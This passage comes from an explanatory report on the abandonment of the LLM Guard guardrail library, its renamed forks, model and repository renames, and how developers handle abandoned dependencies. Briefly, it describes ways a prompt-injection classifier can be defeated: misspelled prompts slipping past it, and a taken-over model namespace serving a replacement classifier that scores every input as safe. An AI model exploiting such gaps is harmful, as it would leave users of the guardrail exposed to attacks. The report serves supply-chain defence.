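| tokio-tar | Fork of async-tar | No patched release |
| krata-tokio-tar | Fork of tokio-tar, by Edera | Patched, then marked for archiving |
| astral-tokio-tar | Fork of krata-tokio-tar, by Astral | Patched in version 0.5.6 |

Edera's Zenla told CyberScoop, "we couldn't just submit one patch upstream". Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar published a security contact, so the developers had to track down the maintainers. They also warned several projects that used the packages, but most didn't reply. This all happened under a 60-day embargo, which kept the flaw secret so that maintainers could prepare.

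According to Edera's timeline, someone from tokio-tar answered on 22 August and Edera shared the patch. The package still had no fixed release when the embargo ended on 21 October. The patch had taken a day to write, but tokio-tar lacked somebody willing to check it, publish it and take responsibility for the package again.

RustSec, the Rust community's advisory database, lists every version of tokio-tar up to 0.3.1 as affected and recommends switching to another package because tokio-tar is archived. The corresponding OSV (2025) entry links to a separate advisory for astral-tokio-tar. Because each package has its own advisory, a scanner can warn users of either one. This works only if someone knows about the original package and all its forks, as Edera's developers did because they maintained one of the forks.

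Even a fix in the maintained fork didn't reach everyone. Debian, which distributes its own copies of open-source packages, listed the fixed version, 0.5.6, in its development releases, but its stable release, trixie, still had the vulnerable 0.5.2. Debian's security team considered the issue minor and planned no separate security announcement. That judgment may well be right for Debian's users, since the danger depends on what a program does with the archives. Edera's own products, for example, included the vulnerable code but weren't exposed, because they didn't use it for anything critical.

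In May 2026, OSV (2026) published another flaw in the fork, astral-tokio-tar, that also let an attacker hide files in an archive. Moving to the fork had fixed the first flaw, but users depended on Astral to fix this one and had to upgrade to version 0.6.1.

### Rescue or fragmentation

Forking was the only way for tokio-tar's users to get a repaired version without giving up the package's design. Edera suggested the standard tar package as a temporary replacement, but some programs would have needed restructuring to use it. LLM Guard's users are in a similar position, because switching to a fork that keeps the same scanners and settings is much less work, at least at first, than moving to another guardrail.

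The case against forking is that it multiplies that work. Four versions of one package each needed a separate decision about the same flaw. Zhu and colleagues found that duplicated or superseded work was the most common reason for rejection, which also suggests that developers in different forks often solve the same problem separately. If ten companies each keep a private fork of LLM Guard, each has to find a version of transformers that is safe and still runs the scanners. The maintainers of one public fork could do the testing once for all of them.

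Splitting users across forks harms a guardrail more than an ordinary package, because maintainers rely partly on users' reports of mistakes to keep the guardrail's classifier current. If LLM Guard's users spread across several forks, each maintainer will receive fewer reports, and none may have enough examples to retrain the model. In an ordinary package, one good bug report is usually enough to fix a parsing error.

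In response, Edera announced that it would archive its own fork, krata-tokio-tar, so that everyone could concentrate on Astral's version. When an abandoned package has several forks, the best outcome is probably for users and maintainers to settle on one. This was easier for tokio-tar because Astral already depended on the package for uv, its widely used Python installer, and had paid staff to maintain it.

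LLM Guard has no obvious equivalent of Astral. A fork called LLM Guard Rails already exists, and its publisher lists fixes that Protect AI never released, but no known company backs it. Download counts on pepy.tech suggest that many people were still using the original in mid-2026. Some of them could help maintain a shared fork, since they would otherwise have to make the same fixes alone.

Until that happens, a team that adopts LLM Guard Rails relies on one small publisher to notice and fix new flaws. The team may have to make the fixes itself, and contributing them to the fork would save other users from repeating the work.

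## What breaks when a project, package or model is renamed

A team that moves from LLM Guard to LLM Guard Rails gets mostly the same scanners under different names. Each tool has at least five names, and changing one doesn't change the others.

| Name | LLM Guard | LLM Guard Rails | Effect of a change on existing installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | LLM Guard | LLM Guard Rails | None |
| Repository address | protectai/llm-guard | Nikhilsinghbora/llm-guardrails | Installed copies still work, but downloads from the old address need a redirect |
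| Registry package | llm-guard | llm-guardrails-maintained | Installed copies still work, but get no updates published under the new name |
| Import name | llm_guard | Not given on its PyPI pages | Code that uses the old name fails after an upgrade |
| Model identifier | protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2 | Not given on its PyPI pages | Saved copies still work, but new downloads need a redirect |

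The import name is the word a developer writes in code to load a package. A fork that keeps the original's import name saves its users from editing their code, but the two packages then install into the same folder. If a developer installs both, pip overwrites files from the first without warning, and uninstalling either one can delete files the other needs.

PyPI has no redirects between packages. A maintainer who wants a new name has to publish a second package and ask users to switch. Whoever controls the old name can publish a final release that installs the new package. The publisher of LLM Guard Rails can't do this because Protect AI controls llm-guard, so upgrading llm-guard won't install the fork.

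Renaming a repository can also create a mismatch with the names of files inside it. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Changing name of packaged and published model*, a developer had published a model under the wrong name. Renaming its repository left the old name on the package file, which caused download problems.

### The classifier that changed owners

Laiyer AI first published LLM Guard's injection classifier in November 2023 as laiyer/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account and model names, so the identifier became protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection when the model moved to Protect AI's account after Protect AI bought Laiyer, although nobody had retrained it.

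The move itself preserved the model's commit history. Protect AI's *Commit History* (2023) goes back to the first commit on 25 November 2023, two months before the purchase. The old address still led to Protect AI's page in January 2025, about a year after the purchase.

The written record is less consistent. Protect AI's changelog now uses the new identifier in its November 2023 entry, although the model was still in Laiyer's account then. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* credits Laiyer with training the model, but its suggested citation lists ProtectAI.com as the author and 2023 as the year. Someone trying to work out which model an old release used will find two names for it.

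Other projects also had the classifier's old name in their code. LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models, offers the classifier as an optional tool, and Protect AI itself proposed the update. According to the commit LangChain's *experimental[minor]: upgrade the prompt injection model*, the model now belonged to Protect AI, which had released a better version the day before. LangChain therefore adopted the new owner's name and the new classifier in the same change.

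That change didn't reach everyone who had copied the old code. In July 2024, Sber's *Hugging Face prompt injection identification*, part of the documentation for its LangChain-based framework GigaChain, still told developers to load the model from laiyer. Early versions of LLM Guard probably load it from there too. Versions 0.3.3 to 0.3.7 came out before the purchase, and LLM Guard didn't specify exact model revisions until 0.3.12. Any installation that loads the model from laiyer depends on the redirect unless it has a saved copy.

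### When a redirect stops

GitHub redirects requests for an old address to the new one when an owner renames a repository or account, or transfers a repository to another account, according to GitHub's *Repository redirects are here*. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* says that redirects cover web pages, issues and the commands developers use to download code and upload changes. They don't cover project websites. LLM Guard's documentation is on protectai.github.io, so links to it could break if Protect AI transferred the repository to another account.

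GitHub stops redirecting a repository's old address when someone creates a new repository there. The original owner can do this by accident, which is why GitHub warns people not to reuse an old name. A stranger can do it only after registering the old account name, which becomes available after the owner renames the account, or 90 days after the owner deletes it. The stranger can then put anything in the new repository.

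GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) argues that a large attack of this kind is very unlikely. When the owner of a popular repository changes its address, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of account and repository name. GitHub counts a repository as popular if it passes certain thresholds, such as a number of downloads. Most developers also install software from registries such as PyPI, where taking over a GitHub address isn't enough to publish a package. Packagist, a registry for PHP, used to be an exception because it copied new releases from GitHub automatically. In May 2022 a researcher took over an old GitHub address and published a package that way, and Packagist has since fixed the problem.

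Hugging Face also redirects requests after a transfer, but its models have less protection. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the account name of a deleted user or organisation. Programs that requested a deleted model would already have been failing, which gave their developers a reason to investigate. But if the old owner had transferred the model before deleting the account, the redirect would keep those programs working until a stranger uploaded a model under the old name, and they would then load the stranger's model without interruption.

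Saraf and Balassiano illustrate this with an invented company that buys another, moves its models and deletes its old account. Laiyer's history matches this example except for the deletion. The laiyer account still existed in July 2024, and nobody else can register the name while it exists. Saraf and Balassiano work for Palo Alto Networks, which completed its purchase of Protect AI six weeks before they published, so the current owner should know about the risk.

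The danger is greater for a guardrail than for most models. A hostile replacement for the classifier could do harm without running any code on the user's machine. It could give every text a low score, so the scanner would pass every injection while appearing to work normally.

Specifying an exact revision, as LLM Guard has done since April 2024, prevents this. A stranger's model can't have the same revision identifier, so the program gets either the original weights or an error. But LangChain's later code loads Protect AI's second classifier by name alone. If someone else ever took over that name, LangChain users who relied on the default would get whatever the new holder published.

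### How many old names are available

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) measured how often this problem arises among MCP servers, programs that give language models access to outside tools and data. It found 1,379 broken links to MCP servers. In 212 of them (15.4%), the GitHub account no longer existed and someone else could register its name.

Links that still worked pointed to another 304 accounts whose old names were available because the owners had moved. These are harder to notice because the redirects still lead to the right code.

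Both figures count available account names, so they probably overstate the number of servers that someone could take over. GitHub may have retired some of the repository names, and some deleted accounts may still have been within the 90-day waiting period. The 15.4% is a share of dead links, not of all MCP servers. For GitHub as a whole, SC Magazine reports that the security company Aqua checked 1.25 million repository names from June 2019 and found 2.95% open to takeover.

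Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that referred to Hugging Face models whose account names were available to register, but gave no exact count or percentage.

Developers can also start using a project's old name after it has been renamed. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) warns that language models may write a project's old address into new configuration files. A developer who accepts the suggestion won't notice that the address is outdated while the redirect works.

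### The fork that told users to install the original

The first release of LLM Guard Rails, 0.3.17, is on PyPI as llm-guardrails-maintained. Its page has a note that the package is coming soon as llm-guardrails and, below that, an instruction to run "pip install llm-guard". That command installs Protect AI's version, which lacks the dependency fixes listed further down the page.

On Python 3.13, pip might refuse to install LLM Guard, which would at least alert the user. On Python 3.11, the installation would succeed and the scanners would work as expected. The simplest way to discover the mistake is to list the installed packages and look for llm-guardrails-maintained.

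The PyPI page for LLM Guard Rails 0.3.17 gives the wrong install command. Release 0.3.18 corrects it, but the publisher can't fix the older page because PyPI doesn't allow edits to the description of an existing release. Neither release uses the promised name, llm-guardrails, which is also the name of the fork's repository. Some users will probably try to install llm-guardrails anyway, so if the name is free on PyPI, the publisher should register it before a stranger does.

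The publisher appears to have missed a line when adapting the original's documentation. Someone who forks a package has to change its name in the installation command, examples, links and settings, and automated tests of the code won't detect a wrong name in the documentation.

### Advisories that go by name

A program that checks an application for known flaws usually starts from an inventory, often called a software bill of materials. This lists every package by registry, name and version. In a common format called a package URL, the entries for LLM Guard and its fork look like this:

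```
pkg:pypi/llm-guard@0.3.16
pkg:pypi/llm-guardrails-maintained@0.3.18
```

Suppose someone finds a flaw in the Secrets scanner and publishes an advisory for llm-guard up to version 0.3.16. A vulnerability checker matches packages by name and then compares versions, so it flags the affected llm-guard package but skips the renamed fork, even if the fork contains the same faulty code.

The gap affects only the code that the fork took from LLM Guard. Both packages list transformers under its usual name, so an advisory for transformers will reach users of both.

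Treating the two package names as equivalent would only partly solve the problem, because their version numbers may conflict. The fork continued LLM Guard's numbering and started at 0.3.17, a number that Protect AI's changelog lists for a version the company never released. If Protect AI published a security fix as 0.3.17, an advisory would list that version as safe, but the fork's 0.3.17 could still have the flaw. A reliable advisory therefore has to list each package's affected versions separately. Comparing commits avoids the naming problem, but works only if the fork kept the original's commit history.

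Renamed models are even harder to track. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is Protect AI's second classifier in a smaller format. HikmaAI didn't retrain the model but stored its weights less precisely, which halved the file from 467 to 233 megabytes. The file therefore has a different hash as well as a different name. A warning about Protect AI's classifier wouldn't match an inventory entry that lists only HikmaAI's name. A person could still make the connection from the title or documentation, since HikmaAI credits the original in both.

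Many people who use models don't look for information about the base model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who only use them. Among publishers, 48.8% considered disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model to reuse, second only to model size. The other users ranked documentation quality second. Hidden or undocumented upstream models concerned 16.0% of publishers but only 6.3% of other users.

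Most reports of problems with AI projects never become advisories. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, and only 320 (0.1%) referred to an entry in CVE, the main public list of software flaws. In one discussion, on the page for Protect AI's first injection classifier, a user reported that misspelled prompts easily got past it. Someone who uses a renamed copy of the injection classifier has little reason to visit the original's page, and no inventory check will direct them there.

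### Garak's old name in research data

The same study cites a discussion about the testing tool Garak as leondz/garak-1104. "leondz" is the account of Leon Derczynski, who created the tool, but the project has since moved to NVIDIA/garak.

The old name probably came from the way the researchers collected their data. They searched the documentation of 687,653 Hugging Face models available on 20 January 2025 for links to GitHub, and found 8,972 distinct links between projects on the two sites. A link keeps the address its writer used at the time, and the redirect still lets a program download the discussions.

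The citation still identifies the right discussion, so the old name does little harm here. Old names matter more when researchers count or combine projects. If one model's documentation links to leondz/garak and another's to NVIDIA/garak, a program that compares addresses will count two projects and may collect every discussion twice. A researcher who searches the published data for NVIDIA/garak could wrongly conclude that the study left Garak out.

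GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames the repository. Researchers who record that number along with the address can still identify the repository after a rename. They can also tell whether a stranger has taken over the address, because the replacement repository has a different number.

### Credit, licences and trademarks

A new name may mean that a project has a new owner, or that someone has forked it openly or copied it without saying so. Licences and trademark law treat these cases differently.

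| Case | What users can see | What the licence requires | What trademark law generally requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open change of owner, as with Laiyer's classifier | A redirect and the full commit history | Nothing new from an owner who acquires the copyright, and users keep the rights they already had | The new owner can acquire the name along with the business |
| Renamed fork with attribution, as with LLM Guard Rails | A statement of where the code came from | The fork must keep the original copyright notice and licence text | The fork's name must not make people think the original's owner is behind it |
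| Copy without attribution or history | Nothing that links it to the original | The copier must keep the same notices, and breaches the licence by removing them | Nothing, unless the copier uses the original's name or a similar one |

A redirect on Hugging Face is good evidence that the old owner agreed to a transfer. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a person who moves a model between organisations needs administrator rights in the old one and at least permission to make changes in the new one. Anyone else has to ask Hugging Face's staff.

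The MIT licence, which covers LLM Guard's code, lets anyone copy, change, rename and sell the software. Its main condition is that every copy, or substantial part of one, must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers the classifier, also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to mark the files they changed. The GNU General Public License requires anyone who distributes a changed version to offer its source code under the same licence.

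None of these licences lets a fork's publisher present it as the original. The MIT licence doesn't mention trademarks, and Apache 2.0 grants no right to use the owner's product names except as is customary when describing the work's origin. The publisher therefore has to keep the old owner's name in the copyright notice but avoid a confusingly similar product name.

Guardrails AI gave its fork of jsonformer a clear name, guardrails-jsonformer, and credits the original's developer in the PyPI description. "LLM Guard Rails", used for a fork of LLM Guard, is a riskier name because it contains the whole of the original's. Whether it infringes a trademark depends on whether Protect AI or its owner has rights in "LLM Guard". That name is hard to protect because it mostly describes what the product does. The fork's page credits Protect AI in its opening lines, which makes confusion less likely.

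Copies without attribution are hard to count. Hugging Face records when someone copies an application with the site's duplication feature, and *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 23,533 such copies among 938,602 applications (2.5%). Downloading the files and uploading them again leaves no such record.

A renamed copy can comply with its licence and still be hard to find. Someone could copy LLM Guard under a new name, discard its commit history and keep Protect AI's copyright notice in one text file. That would satisfy the MIT licence, but checks based on package names or shared commits would miss the copy.

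## How users find out and what they do

When Protect AI archived LLM Guard, GitHub put a notice at the top of the project's page. Installing the library from PyPI doesn't display that notice, so someone on the team using it has to discover that maintenance has stopped, judge whether it matters and decide what to do. Most research on how developers handle abandoned dependencies covers ordinary JavaScript and Python packages.

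### Direct and indirect dependents

The online shop in the refund example lists llm-guard in its requirements, which makes it a direct dependent. If the shop's developers publish their refund assistant as a package and a travel company installs it, the travel company also runs LLM Guard, as an indirect dependent. Its developers may never have heard of the library, and they can't easily remove it unless the shop's developers replace it first.

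Researchers call a project exposed if it depends on a package when that package's maintainers abandon it. They measure the time until removal from the date of abandonment to the commit that deletes the package from the project's requirements. Projects that still have the package when the study ends, or that become inactive before removing it, are censored, like still-active tools in a survival analysis.

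### What developers did when npm packages stopped

The largest measurement of this kind comes from *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025), a study of the main registry for JavaScript. The researchers started with about 1.06 million packages and kept the 36,164 that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They dropped 940 that shared a repository with other packages and 7,124 that had too little activity to notice if it stopped, which left 28,100.

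A package counted as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, by archiving the repository, adding a "no maintenance intended" badge or writing a notice near the top of the documentation. It also counted if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years with none. By these rules, maintainers abandoned 4,108 packages (15%) in six years. The true share is probably higher, because the rules miss packages whose activity faded slowly, and the second rule could only detect packages that stopped in the middle two of the six years.

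The researchers searched for exposed projects in World of Code, an archive of nearly all public source code. About 2.05 million GitHub projects had listed one of the abandoned packages at some time, and the researchers examined a random 60,000. Of these, 8,305 had depended directly on the package when its maintainers abandoned it, and 2,288 of those received at least one commit afterwards. Scaling the sample up to all 2.05 million projects gives about 283,000 exposed projects, 78,000 of them still active.

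This averages only 19 active projects per abandoned package, although GitHub's lists of dependents often show thousands. Many of the listed projects were already inactive, depended on the package only indirectly or adopted it later. A departing maintainer could write to 19 projects, but no existing tool reliably identifies them.

The researchers then checked what the exposed projects had done by September 2023 and compared this with how projects responded to new versions of their dependencies.

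| Event | Active projects exposed | Response | Projects that responded | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers abandon a package | 2,288 | Remove it | 419 (18%) | 13.5 months |
| Ordinary new version | 7,916 | Upgrade | 1,366 (17%) | 10.5 months |
| Version that fixes a security flaw | 3,857 | Upgrade | 1,720 (45%) | 8.5 months |

The 18% understates how well-maintained projects respond, because it includes projects that went quiet soon after the abandonment. The table also leaves out automatic upgrades in projects that accept a range of versions, which covered 70% of the security fixes the researchers analysed. Nothing removes an abandoned package automatically, so the gap between the two responses is wider than the table shows.

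Projects were more likely to remove an abandoned dependency within two years if they kept their other dependencies up to date, or if they had contributor guidelines, a code of conduct and similar documents. Using a program such as Dependabot made no significant difference, probably because these programs mainly report new versions and known flaws, and an abandoned package may have neither.

### The effect of an explicit notice

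Miller and colleagues also compared packages whose maintainers had announced the end with packages that simply went silent. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate of an event at any given time. Among projects that still had the package, those facing an explicit notice removed it at 1.58 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 1.98. If S(t) is the share of projects that still have the package at time t, the model implies:

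$$S_{\text{notice}}(t) = S_{\text{silent}}(t)^{1.58}$$

Suppose 18% of projects have removed a package abandoned without a notice by some date, and 82% still have it. With a notice, 73% would still have it (0.82 to the power of 1.58), so removals would rise to 27% (confidence interval 22% to 32%).

Part of the effect may come from the researchers' choice of starting date. If a package was abandoned without notice, they counted from its last commit, when nobody could yet know it was the last. If the maintainer posted a notice, they counted from that day, when users could already read it. Maintainers who post a notice may also be more likely to suggest a replacement, which makes leaving easier. The researchers still have good grounds to recommend a notice, because posting one takes almost no effort.

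LLM Guard's users saw releases stop and then, about fourteen months after the last one, saw the project archived. It is uncertain whether they responded like npm users, because the study covers open projects on GitHub and many applications that use a guardrail are private. A company may also replace a security tool faster than a date-formatting utility.

### Most Python users don't hear about it

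Most guardrail libraries are Python packages, and Python users are poorly informed when a package is abandoned. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) examined all 415,151 packages on PyPI in January 2023 and found 103,733 inactive. It counted a package as inactive if it had gone a year without commits and was overdue for a release, judging by its own past schedule.

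The paper identified 9,173 packages whose developers had declared an end to maintenance, mostly by archiving the repository on GitHub. It describes these as 1% of the inactive packages, but by its own counts they are nearly 9%. Either way, most inactive packages came with no explanation. Only 8.7% of the announcements named an alternative.

The researchers surveyed 106 developers whose packages depended on one of the deprecated packages. The deprecation had been public for at least six months in every case, but two-thirds of the developers didn't know about it, and some thanked the researchers for telling them. More than two-thirds rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained, although 89.5% wanted someone to tell them.

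A second survey went to developers of inactive packages that had no deprecation announcement. Of the 118 who replied, more than half said their package was deprecated, but 75.4% had no plans to announce it. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, and 38.1% didn't know how to make an announcement. About one in 18 of the people invited to either survey replied, so the percentages are rough. People who care about maintenance were probably more likely to answer, so the share of users who don't know about a deprecation may be higher.

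In the surveys, 82.1% of users said they would look for an alternative if they learned that a dependency was deprecated, and 70.8% said they would remove it. In the npm study, 18% actually did. The two groups differ, but much of the gap probably comes from people who never hear the news or don't have time to act on it.

### What PyPI shows today

Since that study, PyPI has given maintainers a simple way to announce that a project is no longer maintained. Before 2025, they could add an "Inactive" label, but only by publishing another release, and older releases kept their old labels. In January 2025, PyPI began letting owners archive a project from its settings page (PyPI, 2025). The project page then shows a banner, and PyPI blocks new uploads. Users can still install existing versions, and the owner can reverse the decision.

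PyPI's *uv-secure* page is a good example of how to tell users that a project has been archived. Below a banner ending "No new releases are expected", the maintainer explains why development has stopped and names three alternatives. PyPI advises maintainers to publish a final release with an explanation like this before they archive a project.

Archiving a repository on GitHub doesn't archive the package on PyPI. Protect AI would have had to do both, and a developer who reads only the PyPI page depends on the package being archived there to find out that the project has been archived.

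A banner also does little for people who install packages from the command line, so in August 2025 PyPI (2025) began publishing each project's status in a form that installers can read. The statuses were "active", "archived" and "quarantined" (for suspected malware). According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers*, an installer may warn users about an archived project but doesn't have to. A project with no stated status counts as active, so a package abandoned without notice looks the same to an installer as one with daily commits.

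In June 2026, Astral announced a preview of uv audit, a command in its Python installer, uv, that reports known flaws and "adverse" statuses such as deprecation. A developer has to run the command, and it can only report a status that an owner or PyPI has set. The check is useful partly because many teams install from a saved list of exact files, and Astral points out that such a list doesn't show later changes of status on the registry.

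### Stars, downloads and the last commit

Without an announcement, developers rely on indirect signs. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers whose projects had depended on abandoned packages from npm, PyPI or PHP's Composer. When asked how they judge the risk of abandonment before adopting a package, 16 mentioned popularity, such as stars or the number of users, 12 mentioned how recent or frequent the releases were, and 11 mentioned commits.

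Popularity is the weakest of these signs. In the npm study, abandoned and maintained packages had similar star counts and peak downloads. CleverHans had the most stars of any robustness tool but no recent commits. LLM Guard gained about 300 stars between roughly May 2026 and the autumn, the period in which it was archived.

Stars don't show how careful a project's own developers are, either. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied applications whose AI model the provider had withdrawn. Excluding model catalogues and similar projects, an estimated 82% of the changes to a new model came after the shutdown date, both in projects without stars and in those with at least 100.

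People can also fake popularity, for instance by buying stars for a project. PyPI warns that the signs developers rely on when a project doesn't state its status "can be manipulated or outright incorrect".

Download counts are hard to interpret because they include automated builds. A team whose tests reinstall every package 100 times a day adds 3,000 downloads a month, so 90 such teams could account for all of the roughly 270,000 that pepy.tech counted for LLM Guard. Many machines still fetch LLM Guard, but the count is a poor measure of how many people recently chose it.

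The date of the last commit is more informative, though a single commit can mislead. Around May 2026, the tracking site beam labelled LLM Guard "dying" and "stale", with the last commit eight months earlier. In a later copy of the page, probably from about October, the project is listed as "stable", with the last commit two months earlier, although Protect AI had archived the repository by then. The timing suggests that this commit came shortly before the archiving, and it may have been the one that announced the end of maintenance.

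The site also gives each project a score out of 1,000, a weighted average of four parts. The parts and weights on the two pages reproduce the totals:

| Part of the score | Weight | Around May 2026, "dying" | Around October 2026, "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code growth | 50% | 659 | 568 |
| Installation | 30% | 500 | 500 |
| Activity | 15% | 140 | 286 |
| Community | 5% | 808 | 819 |
| Total | | 541 | 518 |

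The label improved while the total fell, so it must depend on something else, probably a separate "velocity" score that rose from 0.02 to 0.13 out of 10. Activity makes up only 15% of the total. Half of the activity score comes from "code growth", where LLM Guard scored 659 after eight months without a commit. A developer can learn very little from these numbers about whether anyone will fix the next flaw.

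depscope.dev calls LLM Guard 0.3.16 "safe to use" next to a health score of 47 out of 100. More than half of those points are the full 25 for security, which the package earned by having no known vulnerabilities. It got 10 out of 25 for maintenance and none out of 20 for popularity, despite its downloads. The security score doesn't reflect how outdated its classifier is.

Cankurt's page, on a comparison site with a human editor, marks LLM Guard as deprecated and recommends NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI for new applications. Further down, it still advises readers to "pick LLM Guard" if they need to keep data in-house or avoid per-request charges. A reader who arrives at that paragraph from a search could miss the warning.

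Looking for a statement from the maintainers, then checking whether they have recently answered bug reports, is a better test than any of these scores. For a guardrail, the date of the last change to its classifiers also matters, but the general trackers don't report it.

### When an abandoned dependency matters

Some developers do nothing when they discover that a dependency is no longer maintained, and they may be right. In the interviews by Miller and colleagues, nobody reported a security incident caused by an abandoned package. The technical problems they reported were mostly about compatibility. One team, for example, had to replace a core library because it didn't work with Python 3. Seven developers described cases with no meaningful effect, and one of them worked at a company that had relied on an unsupported package for years.

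Another interviewee disagreed with that attitude, arguing that abandonment is always a burden because a team has to prepare for breakage or vulnerabilities even if neither ever comes. The researchers express the expected burden as the probability that abandonment will affect the project multiplied by the effort of responding. A team can reduce that effort in advance, for instance by keeping all its calls to a package in one file.

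The lack of reported incidents is less reassuring for guardrails, because missed attacks are hard to notice. A developer could honestly report no incidents after many attacks had succeeded.

Miller, He and colleagues, in *Designing Abandabot*, tried to work out which cases deserve attention. Abandabot is a proposed program that would tell developers about abandoned dependencies without burying them in alerts. The researchers interviewed 22 maintainers of JavaScript projects and found four factors that made an abandonment matter:

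- **Depth of integration** is how much of the project's code a team would have to change to remove the package.
- **Availability of alternatives** covers other packages, maintained forks and features built into the language. An alternative with similar commands is easier to adopt.
- **Importance of the functionality** depends on the project. Some maintainers didn't mind losing a testing package, while others considered testing essential.
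- **External pressure** is how fast the package's surroundings change. A package that pads text with spaces can go untouched for years, but one that reads TypeScript code has to follow every change to that language.

The researchers then built a classifier that uses a language model to rate each factor from 1 to 5 and decide whether an abandonment would matter. They tested it with 124 other maintainers, who each judged three of their own project's dependencies. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two answers and averages the results. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.68 against the maintainers' first judgments and 0.84 after they read its reasoning.

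People tend to agree with an answer they have just seen, so the researchers treat the two scores as lower and upper bounds. The test shows that the four factors describe fairly well how maintainers think. Nobody followed the projects to see which abandonments caused harm, so the test can't show whether the maintainers were right.

### A worked assessment of LLM Guard

The table below illustrates the four factors using LLM Guard in two applications. The study didn't include LLM Guard, and the ratings are judgments. One application is the shop's refund assistant. The other is an invented internal tool that writes sales reports and uses LLM Guard only to check that a reply is valid JSON and contains no forbidden words.

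| Factor | Refund assistant | Report writer |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of integration | Medium: the code calls only two functions, but the Vault ties the input checks to the output checks | Low: two separate checks on the reply |
| Difficulty of finding an alternative | Medium: other injection classifiers exist, but something also has to restore customers' names | Low: a few lines of ordinary Python can do both |
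| Importance | High: the checks keep card numbers away from the model's provider and block some attacks | Low: a bad report is a nuisance |
| External pressure | High: attackers keep changing their prompts | Low for the checks themselves |
| Sensible response | Start replacing it now | Remove it at the next convenient time |

The four factors don't fully capture one reason for the report writer to act. Installing LLM Guard also installs PyTorch and transformers, so using it for two trivial checks exposes the tool to flaws in large packages it doesn't otherwise need.

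Call counts can be a misleading measure of integration. The refund assistant has one call to scan_prompt and one to scan_output, so a program that counted calls might rank LLM Guard below a logging package. Several of the maintainers raised the same objection.

The 124 maintainers rated external pressure as by far the least useful of the four factors, but it may be the most important for an injection classifier. The study's examples are new language versions and frameworks. Their makers usually announce changes and try not to break other people's software, whereas attackers are trying to get past the classifier.

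### Ways out

Switching to a better-maintained alternative was the most common response among the 33 developers interviewed in 2023. Many others forked the package or copied its code into their own project. They mostly kept these forks to themselves, and only one described offering a fork to other users.

An LLM Guard user can replace the scanners one by one, adopt the LLM Guard Rails fork, keep a private copy, or move to a common interface for several guardrails.

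| Way out | Work at the start | Work that continues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each scanner | Find and test a substitute for every scanner in use | Follow several projects instead of one | The Vault may have no direct substitute |
| Adopt LLM Guard Rails | Change the package name, check the imports and run tests | Watch whether its publisher keeps fixing flaws | It may still use the classifier from May 2024 |
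| Keep a private copy | Save the code and the model weights | Fix dependencies and retrain classifiers | The team becomes the only maintainer |
| Use a common interface | Rewrite the calls and choose a guardrail | Retest whenever the guardrail changes | The interface is another dependency that can stop |

Ben advises teams to list the scanners they use before choosing a replacement. This is good advice whichever product they move to, because a team that uses only one or two simple scanners can replace them in an afternoon.

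Replacing scanners one at a time also lets the team run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a while, with only the old one blocking requests. Someone can then read the texts on which they disagree to find what the new scanner would miss or wrongly flag before customers notice. Attacks that both scanners miss won't appear among these disagreements, so the team also needs a labelled set of recent attacks.

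LLM Guard Rails requires the least change, so it is a reasonable temporary choice for a team that mainly needs newer dependencies. A private copy suits fewer teams. One of the interviewed developers called it "the last thing that anyone wants to do", because whoever copies the code has to maintain it.

A common interface is meant to make the next switch to another guardrail model easier. Mozilla.ai, a company that builds tools for AI developers, describes one in *Introducing any-guardrail*. Guardrail models take input and return results in different formats. any-guardrail handles these differences, so a developer can create a guardrail by name, pass it a text and read whether the text is valid. To try another model, the developer changes the name and any settings the new model requires.

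Mozilla.ai presented any-guardrail mainly as a way to compare open guardrail models. The launch post doesn't describe anything like the Vault, so the refund assistant would need separate software to hide and restore names. The team can switch classifiers by changing one name in the code, but the two may define an attack differently, and a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both. The team therefore has to choose a new threshold and test it on its own traffic.

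The developers interviewed in 2023 widely credited this kind of layer with reducing the work of leaving a package. Kim found that it doesn't make people leave sooner. In projects that already had a layer, 70% of the changes away from retired AI models came after the shutdown date, compared with 72% in projects without one. Kim also concludes that a layer makes the change smaller, but the paper's medians are 20 added lines with a layer and 8 without, perhaps because projects with layers are larger. Only 115 of the 3,931 changes came from projects that already had a layer, so neither comparison is precise.

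Longer notice was more clearly associated with timely moves. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, about 14% of the changes came late. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 79% to 98% came late, depending on the model. Moving off the Assistants API takes more rewriting than changing a model's name, and that extra work may also have led developers to plan ahead.

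Unlike these developers, guardrail users have no fixed date by which they must act. A retired model stops working on a known date, which forces its remaining users to respond. LLM Guard will keep returning results for as long as someone can install it, so teams that want a deadline have to set their own.

Teams could also share the work. In an example from Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, five projects each need one day to replace a package, or five days in total. If one developer spends two days replacing it and writing a guide, the other four projects need half a day each, and the total falls to four days. The developer who writes the guide spends an extra day, so each team has a reason to wait for another to write it. Sharing the work could save more time with LLM Guard, because many teams need to replace the same few scanners.

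### Does abandonment change trust?

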